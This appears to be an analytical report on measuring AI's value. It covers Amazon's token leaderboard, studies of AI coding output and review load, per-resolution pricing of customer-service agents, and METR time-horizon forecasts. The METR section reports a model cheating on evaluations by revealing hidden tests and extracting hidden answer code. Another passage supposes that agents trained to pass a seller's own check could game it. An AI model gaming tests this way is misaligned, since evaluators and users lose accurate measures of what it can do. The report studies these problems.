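Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and tracked their token use on internal leaderboards, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. HCAMag's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'* describes one ranking, Kirorank, which scored activity on the company's coding platform, Kiro. High scorers could earn badges. Some workers set AI agents to pointless tasks to climb the ranking. One told 404 Media that they had cheated after managers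 complained about their low AI use.

Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon said token use would not count in performance reviews, but that employees worried managers were watching it anyway. The ranking therefore worked as a target even though it officially did not affect pay or promotion.

Amazon switched Kirorank off at the end of May. The internal announcement said the ranking had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI. Heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* reports that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, gave staff a different reason. He said padding had raised the company's costs and asked them not to "use AI just for the sake of using AI".

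Amazon replaced the ranking with a metric called "normalised deployments", but reports differ on what it measures. heise online describes it as how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code, which would still be a measure of use. The Miami Herald describes it as AI-assisted code that ships, which would be an output that a developer could raise by shipping many small changes.

Other companies decided that their staff were using too much AI. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta, Uber and AT&T have capped its use. A cap limits spending, but managers learn no more from it than from a leaderboard about which work was worth paying for.

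One reasonable argument for encouraging token use is that people who never try a tool can't benefit from it. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive. But one exceptional engineer is weak evidence, partly because productive people may use more tokens as a result of doing more work. The evidence of padding is also limited, since it comes mostly from anonymous employees. It shows that padding happened, but not how much of total token use it made up.

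### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the later steps for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for hosting software projects. They compared three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete, which arrived in 2022, suggests code as a developer types. Supervised agents, which arrived in early 2025, edit and run code while the developer watches. Autonomous agents work on a task alone and submit a pull request.

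Developers often try a new tool when they are already busy, which would make any tool look effective. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer who never adopted the tool, had been similarly active over the previous 12 weeks and had also just submitted a pull request. They took the matched developer's figures from exactly a year earlier, because someone who appears not to use AI today may be using it privately. They compared how much each developer's output had changed from its own earlier average.

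The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Weekly count | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Cumulative multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 |
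| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate | 1.3 |

A company would conclude that AI had made its developers 17 times as productive if it counted lines of code, but only about 30% more productive if it counted releases. Some of the extra lines represent no extra work, because AI tools tend to write wordy code. But the gains shrink further between commits and releases, which wordy code does not explain.

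The cumulative multiples should be read with caution because they add together effects estimated on different groups of developers. The figure for releases also includes nothing for autonomous agents, which cannot publish a release themselves. The multiples are also averages of individual percentages, which give a lot of weight to people with little output. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 11%. In the study, supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active.

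The matching may not have removed all the effect of busy periods. As a check, the researchers applied the same method to Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. Even if Docker caused none of that rise, a bias of this size would account for only about a fifth of the 109% gain from supervised agents.

### Why unlimited code would not mean unlimited releases

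Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model of bottlenecks. Each stage of production combines the output of the stage before it with further effort, such as checking and integrating the code. If the earlier stage produces A times as much as before and this further effort stays the same, the next stage produces

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

times as much as before. Here θ is the weight on the earlier stage's output. If θ is 0.75, a 1% increase in code raises the next stage's output by about 0.75%. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. When σ is high, plenty of code can compensate for too little review. When it is close to zero, the two have to come in nearly fixed proportions, as buses and drivers do.

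The researchers estimated σ from autocomplete, which helps only with writing code, and got about 0.25. That makes ρ equal to −3. Suppose, as an illustration, that the two inputs have equal weights, so θ is 0.5. Doubling the amount of code then raises the next stage's output by 21%:

(0.5 × 2^−3 + 0.5)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.21

As A grows without limit, the first term disappears, leaving

0.5^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26

Output can't rise by more than 26% unless people also put in more effort, however much code the AI writes. Most of that gain comes from the first doubling of AI-written code.

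The weight that best fits the autocomplete data is 0.75 rather than 0.5, which raises the limit for a single stage to 59%. But code passes through five further stages before it becomes a release, and each stage reduces the gain. Applying the formula five times gives a limit of

(1 − 0.75^5)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.09

or 9% more releases from an unlimited supply of code. For the 228% increase in lines that autocomplete produced, the model also predicts about 9% more releases, close to the measured 10%. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, more than the limit allows for a tool that only writes code. This is consistent with their helping at later stages too, for example by summarising changes for a reviewer.

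The calculation's main weakness is that it holds human effort fixed. A developer who spends less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it, which would raise the limit. The researchers also fitted two numbers to five data points and assumed that neither number changes from stage to stage. They call the model highly stylised and treat the elasticity as suggestive. A good fit to a series of shrinking gains doesn't prove that human review causes them to shrink.

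### More apps, but no more use

A release is still an output, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at new software in app stores. Apple's store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. New Chrome browser extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. The number of new apps in Google's store had been falling each year but began to recover in 2025. There was little change on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

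Total use of the new apps did not grow with their number. The researchers added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. Between 2024 and 2025, these totals were roughly flat for Apple and Google and continued to fall for Chrome. The share of new Apple apps that got fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%.

The researchers seem to go too far when they infer from the rising share of unused apps that the new ones did not suit people's tastes better. If 86% of new apps still had fewer than ten ratings in April 2026, then 14,000 of 100,000 reached ten, compared with at most 10,500 of 50,000 (21%) before the rise. More apps may therefore have found a small audience, even though total use did not increase. Total use would not change if people switched from a popular app to one that suited them better.

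The study measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads. Its data on developers come from public projects, so they leave out most of the software that companies write for themselves or for business customers. The study also has barely a year of data since supervised agents became common, and a new app may need more than three months to find users.

### A target of twice as many pull requests

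*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), examines a mid-sized business software company whose engineers shared a target, unlike the developers in the GitHub study. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to double their productivity within 12 months by using AI. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer per month.

The company reached the target in April 2026, the tenth month. The average number of pull requests per developer active in a given month rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3. On the company's own measure, which counts only merged requests and includes engineers who produced none, the increase was 2.3-fold.

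AI caused only part of this increase. The study covered 802 developers, who started using the tools at different times. Like the study of English waiting times, it used a difference-in-differences design, comparing developers with colleagues whose AI use had not changed. The main estimate was that AI had raised output by about 50% by April 2026. The gain was about 12% when a developer started and grew with use. Some stricter methods gave smaller average effects, one of which was not statistically significant, so the evidence that AI raised output is stronger than the evidence for how much it did.

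The easiest way to game such a target is to split one change into several pull requests. Several findings count against this explanation:

- The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%.
- The number of files and commits in each pull request did not change.
- New features and bug fixes grew faster than the total, while routine maintenance grew at about the average rate.
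- Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

The first finding is weaker evidence than the number of files. Wordy AI code could make each piece longer even if developers were splitting their work, but splitting a change would normally leave fewer files in each part.

The timing is even more persuasive. Everyone had the same target from June 2025, so a response to it should have appeared soon afterwards, including among people who did not use AI. Output hardly changed then, but it rose when each developer started using the tools. However, AI also makes it easier to produce changes of little value, and developers could have started doing that the day they adopted it. He et al. acknowledge that a change in behaviour beginning exactly at adoption is the main alternative explanation.

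The number of pull requests doubled when it was made the target, and at least some of the increase seems to have been real work. This is partial evidence against a simple reading of Goodhart's law, under which the target should have made the count meaningless. One reason may be that the target covered the whole organisation, so individual developers had little to gain by inflating their own counts. Conditions were also favourable, since the company put no limit on spending on AI tools and had many new projects.

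Tokens would have been a much worse measure at the same company. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, the main AI tool, rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold.

### What the pull-request count missed

Someone has to review each pull request, and the target did not cover that work. Pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

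Most of the extra reviewing was superficial or automated. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI tools reviewed 84%, up from 19%. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 there were 310 a year later, so the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

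The obvious signs of bad code did not get worse. Reverts, in which developers undo an earlier change, remained a steady or slightly falling share of the total. Developers were also no more likely than expected to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix. These results are reassuring about sudden failures but not about slower ones, because developers have to notice a fault before they can revert it, and code that works today may still be hard to maintain. Nobody in this study independently judged whether the merged code was good, whereas the SWE-bench maintainers reviewed patches that had passed the tests and rejected many of them.

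Careful review also got slower. Among pull requests that received a written comment from a person, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to completion before the surge and at least 73 hours in 2026. The overall figure recovered because more changes bypassed careful review. The pressure fell on work that had no target, as it did when the English eye clinic cancelled follow-up appointments, though here the researchers found no measurable harm.

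### Developers who believed they were faster

Instead of counting, firms can ask developers whether AI helps them, but METR's 2025 trial suggests that their answers may be unreliable. METR randomly decided whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each task. They were 19% slower with AI but believed it had made them faster.

The trial measured time and assigned the tools at random, so its result can't be explained by padded output or by differences between developers who choose to use AI and those who don't. But it tested tools from early 2025, and its result no longer describes current ones. METR later ran a follow-up with newer tools and thought it likely that AI was now speeding developers up. It could not reliably estimate the speedup, because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, and some kept the tasks where they most wanted to use it out of the study.

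He and colleagues suggest two reasons why the trial and their own study might differ. First, a short trial captures only the initial effect of the tools, before developers have had much practice. Second, METR's developers worked on mature projects, where AI may help less. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones.

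### Gaming, bottlenecks or delay

A large rise in code with a small rise in software use could have at least three causes. People may be producing code or tokens just to raise a number. The code may be useful but held up by a shortage of reviewers, or of people willing to try a new app. Or it may need more time to reach users. These causes need different remedies, such as abolishing a leaderboard that encourages padding or hiring reviewers to shorten a review queue.

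Gaming should decline when the reward for it disappears. Amazon could test this with its own records from before and after it switched off Kirorank. If token use fell sharply while the amount of working software stayed the same, much of the use that stopped was probably padding. Amazon also told staff at the time to stop wasting tokens, so it would need to compare the ranked teams with teams that never appeared on the ranking.

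A company could test for a review bottleneck by giving some randomly chosen teams more reviewers. If releases rise in those teams, review was holding them back. If they don't, the extra code may not have been worth releasing, or the shortage may be at a later stage, such as deciding what to build. An app store could run an equivalent test by showing a random selection of new apps to more people. If people try those apps and keep them, the problem was getting noticed. If they delete them, the problem was more likely quality. Demirer and colleagues say they cannot distinguish between these two explanations with their data.

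Delay is the easiest explanation to test but takes the longest, because researchers would need to follow the same developers and apps for two or three years. If delay is the cause, the gap should narrow as more time passes after each group's adoption. The GitHub data show some sign of this, since the effect of supervised agents on commits was immediate, while their effect on releases built up gradually after adoption. But AI tools improve over the same years, so a narrowing gap could also mean that newer tools are removing a bottleneck. Comparing groups that adopted at different times, at the same number of months after adoption, would help to separate these explanations.

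The company with the doubling target knows how many changes it merged, but the study did not include its issue tracker or release records, and the data do not show whether customers used what the developers built. The company could link each pull request to a feature, and each feature to its use six months later, to see how many of the extra changes led to features that people used. It would still have to solve the attribution problem before crediting AI with the result.

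## Customer-service agents paid per resolved conversation

Several sellers of AI customer-service agents charge their clients only when the agent resolves a conversation, whereas a software firm that buys AI by the token pays the same whether or not anybody uses the result. Clients want their customers' problems solved, but the seller can't observe that, so it bills for conversations that end in a particular way.

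### From seats to resolutions

Sellers of customer-service software traditionally charged per seat, meaning for each employee who used it. In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, Intercom's head of pricing, Aisling O'Reilly, explains that this would not work for an AI agent because a client with 1,000 support staff might eventually need only 200, so Intercom would earn less as its agent improved. Intercom also considered charging per conversation, but in early 2023 clients were reluctant to pay for something that might not work. It launched its agent, Fin, that year at $0.99 per resolution. Intercom has since renamed itself Fin, and Salesforce completed its purchase of the company in September 2026 (Salesforce, 2026).

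Other sellers charged for different units before they introduced a price per resolution. The Pricing Conundrum's *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice* describes how Salesforce launched its Agentforce agents in late 2024 at $2 per conversation, then added a price of about $0.10 per action and later a licence per user. Salesforce added a price per resolution in July 2026, for a new product called Help Agent. HubSpot charged $1 per conversation its agent handled until April 2026, when it switched to $0.50 per conversation resolved.

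### What each seller bills for

All four sellers can treat a customer's silence as success, but they differ on how long the silence must last and what can cancel the charge.

| Agent | Price per resolution | When silence counts | Who or what decides | Handoffs to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | $0.99 | 24 hours after the agent's last answer | Fin's rules | Free if the customer asks for a person, billed if the client's own procedure ends in one |
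| Zendesk | $1.50 with a commitment, otherwise $2.00 | After 72 hours, if the conversation passes a check | Zendesk's language model | Free |
| Salesforce Help Agent | $2.00 | After two hours for messages or 10 minutes for calls | Salesforce's rules | Free, unless the customer's final feedback is positive |
| HubSpot | $0.50 | 72 hours after the customer's last message | HubSpot's rules | Free only if the customer asks for or triggers one |

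Fin counts a reply such as "Ok thanks" as a confirmed resolution and no reply as an assumed one, and charges the same price for both. If a frustrated customer leaves without replying, Fin counts that as an assumed resolution unless it has detected the frustration and passed the conversation to a person. Fin does not charge if its last message was a question and the customer never replied. It also cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, even in another billing period.

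Fin generally promises not to charge when a customer asks for a person, but one exception applies. According to Sher, in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a client can have the agent collect details before transferring a customer. If the customer asks for a person and then doesn't reply to the request for details, Fin records a resolution and charges for it.

HubSpot's *Understand the customer agent* sets a lower standard for a charge. The agent must have shared a source, such as a help article, or performed an action, such as a password reset. A transfer prevents a charge only if the customer asked for it or triggered it through a phrase or guideline the client had set up. The result is final after 72 hours, even if the customer then complains or asks for a person. A customer might try the suggested fix four days later and email to say it failed. Fin would cancel its charge if the reply came in the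 same conversation. HubSpot would keep the first charge and could add a second if its agent answered again.

According to Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, Salesforce counts a conversation as resolved only if it has at least two turns of messages and the final feedback isn't explicitly negative. The customer must also either finish without going to a person or give positive feedback at the end.

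Of the four sellers, only Zendesk has rules that add a check on silent customers. After 72 hours without a follow-up, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the agent met the request. Conversations that pass are "verified resolutions" and use up the client's paid allowance, while those that fail are "contained resolutions" and are free. A fifth seller, Atlassian, also has a language model judge conversations and charges $1.00 per resolution, according to its *Manage usage for AI agent resolutions*.

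Zendesk now counts resolutions more strictly for billing than for performance reports. Zendesk (2026) announced that from 18 May the automated resolution rate on clients' dashboards would include contained resolutions as well as verified ones. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 conversations with 450 verified and 150 contained resolutions, the reported rate would rise from 45% to 60% with no change in the agent. Zendesk also recalculated up to two years of past figures, so the dashboard shows no sudden jump. A manager who has promised a 60% resolution rate could meet that target partly by counting conversations that Zendesk's own check rejected.

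### When a handoff became an outcome

Intercom charged only for resolutions until 12 March 2026, according to its *Understanding Fin outcomes*. Since then, it has charged for "outcomes", which also include handoffs to staff when the client has set up a procedure that ends in one. For example, the agent might collect the details of a disputed payment and then pass the case to the billing team.

Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) argues that many clients require a person to approve such cases, and that the agent still saves staff time. This is a reasonable argument for charging something. Craig Durr, an analyst quoted in TechTarget's *Outcome-based AI pricing hits a measurement problem*, gives the example of an agent that verifies a customer and finds the order, which cuts a person's work from 15 minutes to two. A seller paid strictly per resolution earns nothing for the agent's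 work in that case.

But a completed handoff is an output, because the customer's problem is still open when the charge becomes due. The charge is $0.99 whether or not the billing team solves the problem. Fin now also sells an agent that sorts sales leads. It charges $9.99 for each prospect who meets the client's criteria and $0.99 for each who does not, regardless of whether the prospect buys anything.

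Whether a handoff is billed also depends on where the client writes the instruction. A rule that sends all payment disputes to staff is free if the client sets it for the whole account, but a handoff inside a procedure costs $0.99. The customer might not notice the difference.

### The customer who gave up

Customers whose problems are solved usually close the window without saying so, as do customers who have lost patience, and the two may leave identical records. Durr points out that only the customer, who has already left, knows whether the problem was solved, and that the company sending the bill also chooses what to measure instead.

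When Salesforce launched Help Agent, it said there is no charge if a customer "walks away unhappy". Under its billing rules, Salesforce can detect unhappiness only when the customer expresses it. When Martin asked about somebody who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, Salesforce's product head replied that the company has "no visibility" into why customers leave or what they do next. Stripe's interview similarly omits assumed resolutions when it states that clients pay Intercom only when a customer confirms the answer worked.

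Clients have complained about this for some time. In a January 2025 thread on Intercom's forum, *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, one user asked for more options for dealing with customers who dropped out. When Zendesk's earlier rules applied, a client reported on Zendesk's site that an out-of-hours message linking to a contact form had counted as a resolution.

A language model that reads the conversation can catch some of these failures, such as an answer that doesn't address the question, but it can't check what happened afterwards. Zendesk criticises rivals for counting a conversation as resolved when a customer asks about a refund and learns only that refunds take five to seven business days. A more specific answer, such as "your refund will arrive on Friday", would look complete in the transcript even if the refund never arrived. The judges that Quinn and colleagues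 tested on simulated customer-service conversations had the same weakness.

Zendesk said that every resolution would be "independently verified", according to TechRadar's *Zendesk links AI pricing to verified resolution outcomes*, but the verifying model is Zendesk's own. If a seller trained its agent to pass the seller's own check, the agent could learn to write answers that pass without helping the customer, much as chatbots learned to get high scores from a reward model.

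Clients could also game these contracts. If any transfer to staff cancelled the charge, a client could let the agent resolve a conversation and then assign it to an employee to avoid paying. This may be why HubSpot ignores transfers made by the client's staff, and why Fin still charges when an employee closes a conversation that the agent has answered.

### What the bill hides

In a hypothetical month, a company has 10,000 customer-service conversations and pays $0.99 for each one that meets the seller's definition of a resolution. 6,000 conversations meet that definition, but only 4,500 of those customers got the help they needed, and the other 1,500 gave up.

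bill = 6,000 × $0.99 = $5,940

cost per real resolution = $5,940 / 4,500 = $1.32

The seller would report a resolution rate of 60%, while the real rate is 45%. Even the 4,500 real resolutions overstate the agent's effect, since some of these customers would have found the answer on their own.

The extra 33 cents probably costs the company less than losing customers does. If it would have spent $5 on staff time for each of the 1,500 customers who gave up, it appears to have saved $7,500. It may lose far more than that if some of them stop buying from it, but that loss will not appear in the customer-service budget.

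Prices are also hard to compare between sellers. Suppose another seller's agent helps the same 4,500 people, but a language model checks each conversation before the seller bills for it. The check wrongly passes 20% of the 1,500 failures and wrongly rejects 5% of the 4,500 successes. The seller bills for 300 failures and 4,275 successes, so 93% of the billed resolutions are real, compared with 75% for the first seller. At $1.50 each, the bill is about $6,860, or $1.53 per customer helped, which is still more than the first seller charges despite the much more accurate count.

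### Checking a random sample

The company could estimate the real rate by following up a random sample of the billed conversations. Suppose it picks 400 of the 6,000 and asks each customer whether the problem was solved. If all 400 answer and 300 say yes, the estimate is 75%, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 400) ≈ 4.2 percentage points

The real number of resolutions is then probably between about 4,250 and 4,750, and the cost of each between $1.25 and $1.40. This range is narrow enough to show that the seller's count is too high.

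The precision depends almost entirely on the sample size, so a company with 600,000 billed resolutions could also check 400 and get nearly the same margin of error. At $5 per follow-up, checking 400 would cost $2,000. That is a third of the bill in this example, so auditing may not be worthwhile for small clients, but it is cheap for large ones.

Many customers will not answer, and those who gave up may be the least likely to reply. If half of the 300 satisfied customers reply but only a fifth of the 100 others do, the company receives 150 positive answers and 20 negative ones. It would conclude that the agent had solved 88% of the problems, when the actual figure was 75%.

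The client's own records can reduce this bias because they don't depend on a reply. For each conversation in the sample, an employee can check whether the client paid the refund and whether the customer phoned about the same problem within two weeks. Fin's published rule cancels a charge only if the customer returns to the same conversation, not if they phone instead. Like the survey of English emergency patients, these records are outside the control of the organisation being measured.

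Intercom reported an average resolution rate of 67% for Fin in March 2026, and Salesforce reported 76% for Fin in September. Salesforce also says that its agent resolved 70% of 4.3 million inquiries on its own help site. None of these announcements compares the rate with repeat contact, satisfaction or customer retention, and no independent study seems to have done so. Fin's nine-point rise could reflect better answers, easier questions or more customers giving up.

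### Klarna's assistant

Klarna, a Swedish payments company that built its assistant with OpenAI, published more than a resolution rate, and its chief executive later spoke openly about quality. However, Klarna is not an example of per-resolution pricing.

In February 2024 Klarna announced that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. Customers resolved their problems in under two minutes, compared with 11 before. Klarna reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human staff and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%. It expected the assistant to increase its profit by $40 million that year.

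The fall in repeat inquiries is the most useful of these figures, because a customer who comes back probably did not get help the first time. But repeat inquiries also fall when customers give up. The comparison of times is weaker evidence, since an assistant that takes two-thirds of chats probably takes the easier ones. All the figures came from the company itself.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost in organising its customer service, and that quality had fallen as a result. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person, starting with a small pilot of remote staff on flexible hours.

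Klarna kept the assistant, and in November 2025 said it was doing work equivalent to that of 853 full-time staff and had saved $60 million. By then the company intended to keep automating routine questions while also offering human service. Siemiatkowski gave no figures for the decline in quality, so it is unclear which of the 2024 measures, if any, failed to reflect it.

### The case for paying by resolution

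Despite these problems, a price per resolution has an advantage over a price per conversation or per token, because the seller is not paid for failures it acknowledges. If half of the 6,000 customers had asked for a person, the seller's income would have fallen by half. O'Reilly says this risk has made all of Intercom focus on raising the resolution rate. According to a GTMnow podcast, the company also offered a guarantee of up to $1 million if the agent missed its resolution targets. Both incentives depend on the same definition of a resolution, so the company benefits from unnoticed failures as well as from real help.

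Paying per resolution works best for simple requests whose outcome both the vendor and the client can check, such as resetting a password or finding an order. After a password reset, the client can see in its own system whether the customer logged in, so it relies less on the customer's silence as a sign that the problem was solved.

Durr argues that the share of work an agent takes on matters more than its price, and that an agent charging $2.00 per resolved conversation and resolving 70% is better than one charging $0.50 and resolving 30%. For 10,000 conversations, the first agent costs $14,000 and leaves 3,000 for staff, while the second costs $1,500 and leaves 7,000. The first is cheaper overall only if a conversation with staff costs more than about $3.13. If a quarter of the customers each agent is counted as having helped then phone the company, and the company is still charged for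 those conversations, the threshold rises to about $4.17.

### Contract terms

Durr advises clients to get the definition of a resolution in writing, including whether silence counts as one, and to test it on four real cases: one the agent handled fully, one it passed on immediately, one it passed on after a diagnosis, and one it completed with a person's approval. He also recommends checking for minimum charges. Fin's base plan for clients who use another company's software costs $49 a month and includes 50 resolutions, so a client with only five resolutions in a month pays $9.80 for each.

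The terms should also stay fixed for the length of the contract. Salesforce's *Flex Credits Rate Card* (2026) sets the price of a Help Agent resolution at 400 credits but allows Salesforce to change the rates and categories. Mansfield, who advises companies on software contracts, recommends negotiating protection against price rises during the term and at renewal.

Salesforce told Martin that, in a dispute, it can provide session counts and full transcripts so the client can verify that Salesforce applied the rules correctly. Those records would show whether a customer was silent for two hours, but they wouldn't settle whether the customer got any help.

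A stronger contract term would base the bill on a random sample of claimed resolutions, checked by someone other than the seller. In the example above, the seller claimed 6,000 resolutions and the sample confirmed 75%, so the client would pay for 4,500, or $4,455. Sampling error would add noise of about $250 either way, in exchange for less distortion. The seller would probably ask for a higher price. At $1.32 per confirmed resolution, the client would again pay $5,940, but the seller would no longer earn more when customers gave up.

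## Forecasts of AI progress built on test scores and output counts

A seller that counts too many resolutions overcharges its client for that month. Any gap between a measure and the intended outcome also affects the date a forecaster predicts by extending counts or test scores into the future.

Suppose that the longest task an AI system can complete in a test doubles every four months, but that at work, where tasks are messier, it can manage only tasks one-eighth as long. Eight is three doublings, so performance at work reaches any given length a year after the test score does:

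delay = doubling time × log₂(gap) = 4 × 3 = 12 months

A constant gap between test scores and performance at work delays the forecast by a fixed amount. If test scores grow faster than performance at work, the gap widens and the forecast is more wrong for later dates.

Many forecasts start from a chart by METR, the organisation that asked maintainers to review SWE-bench patches. *How do you measure an AI boom?*, in The Indian Express, reports that AI researchers and Wall Street investors study the chart obsessively and that OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to outdo each other's scores, so the measure is already something of a target.

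### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes, not how long the model runs.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. For most tasks, METR pays skilled contractors to work as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For the others it relies on expert estimates or on times from people checking the task. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

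probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon, and k describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. Setting the probability to 80% gives the 80% horizon:

t = h × 0.25^(1/k)

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR first estimated the model's 50% horizon at four hours and 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. Those two figures imply a shallow curve, with k at about 0.58. On that curve, the model would have about a one-in-three chance of completing a 16-hour task, but its 99% horizon would be about seven seconds. Nobody has measured the 99% horizon. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones.

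Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that success half the time is a low bar when the main weakness of these systems is unreliability. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and expects the same at higher success rates. If so, the choice of success rate changes the date of a forecast but not the trend. If the 80% horizon doubles every four months, it would take about 14 months to grow from Opus 4.5's level to the length of that model's 50% horizon.

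The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a 3.3-fold increase each year. For more recent models, *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, puts the doubling time at about three and a half months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks, and most of the new figures fell within the margins of error of the earlier estimates.

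The task set is now running out of hard tasks. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to the chart in May 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Even below that limit, the uncertainty is large. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval around Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon ran from five hours to 66. That range covers 15 months of progress at a four-month doubling time. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the same model was slightly above the trend at 50% success but on or slightly below it at 80%, so this result is poor evidence that progress had sped up.

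### What the tasks leave out

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and clearly specified so that a program can score them. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of ways the tasks differ from real work. The tasks involve no other people or agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the graph about whether AI will replace many workers.

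That goes too far, because a model that fails at tidy tasks is unlikely to succeed at messy versions of them. But METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole, as the SWE-bench maintainers did.

The human times come from contractors who are skilled but new to each task. An employee who knows the project may need much less time, so a two-hour horizon doesn't cover everything that such an employee does in two hours.

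### One model, three horizons

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard software. METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

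The estimated horizon depends on how METR scores those runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The last estimate is at least 24 times the first, or about 4.6 doublings. With a doubling time of four months, changing the scoring rule shifts the model's estimate by about 18 months of progress. The interval in the first row alone spans 12 months.

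None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting a cheating run as a failure understates the model's ability if it could also have done the task honestly. Counting the run as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative for a horizon of this length. METR also believes the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats.

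METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. That is reasonable in a risk assessment, but a forecaster can't treat the judgement as new evidence that the trend has continued, because METR used the trend to reach it.

### Success rates on real work

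In autumn 2026 OpenAI and Google published data on how often AI completed tasks of different lengths for their own staff. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from these data that AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He raised OpenAI's reported figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

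Other forecasters had estimated current horizons from an index of benchmark scores. Their estimates of the 80% horizon were between about six and nine hours, which is 33 times as long as the horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google.

The two kinds of estimate measure different things, because METR times people who are new to a task. Naam notes that specialists could be up to ten times faster. Even if that explained a full factor of ten, a three- or fourfold gap would remain. Staff may also give AI different kinds of work from those in a benchmark.

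The rate of growth matters more for a forecast. If the length of task that AI can complete with 80% success starts at just under nine hours and doubles every four months, it will reach a month's work, or 160 hours, in about 17 months. If it starts at 16 minutes, it will take 37 months at the same rate of growth, or 65 months if it doubles every seven months. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, but four months is a short period for judging a trend.

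### What the laboratories count

AI companies also publish figures from their own research departments. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2021–2024. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude does most of the work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

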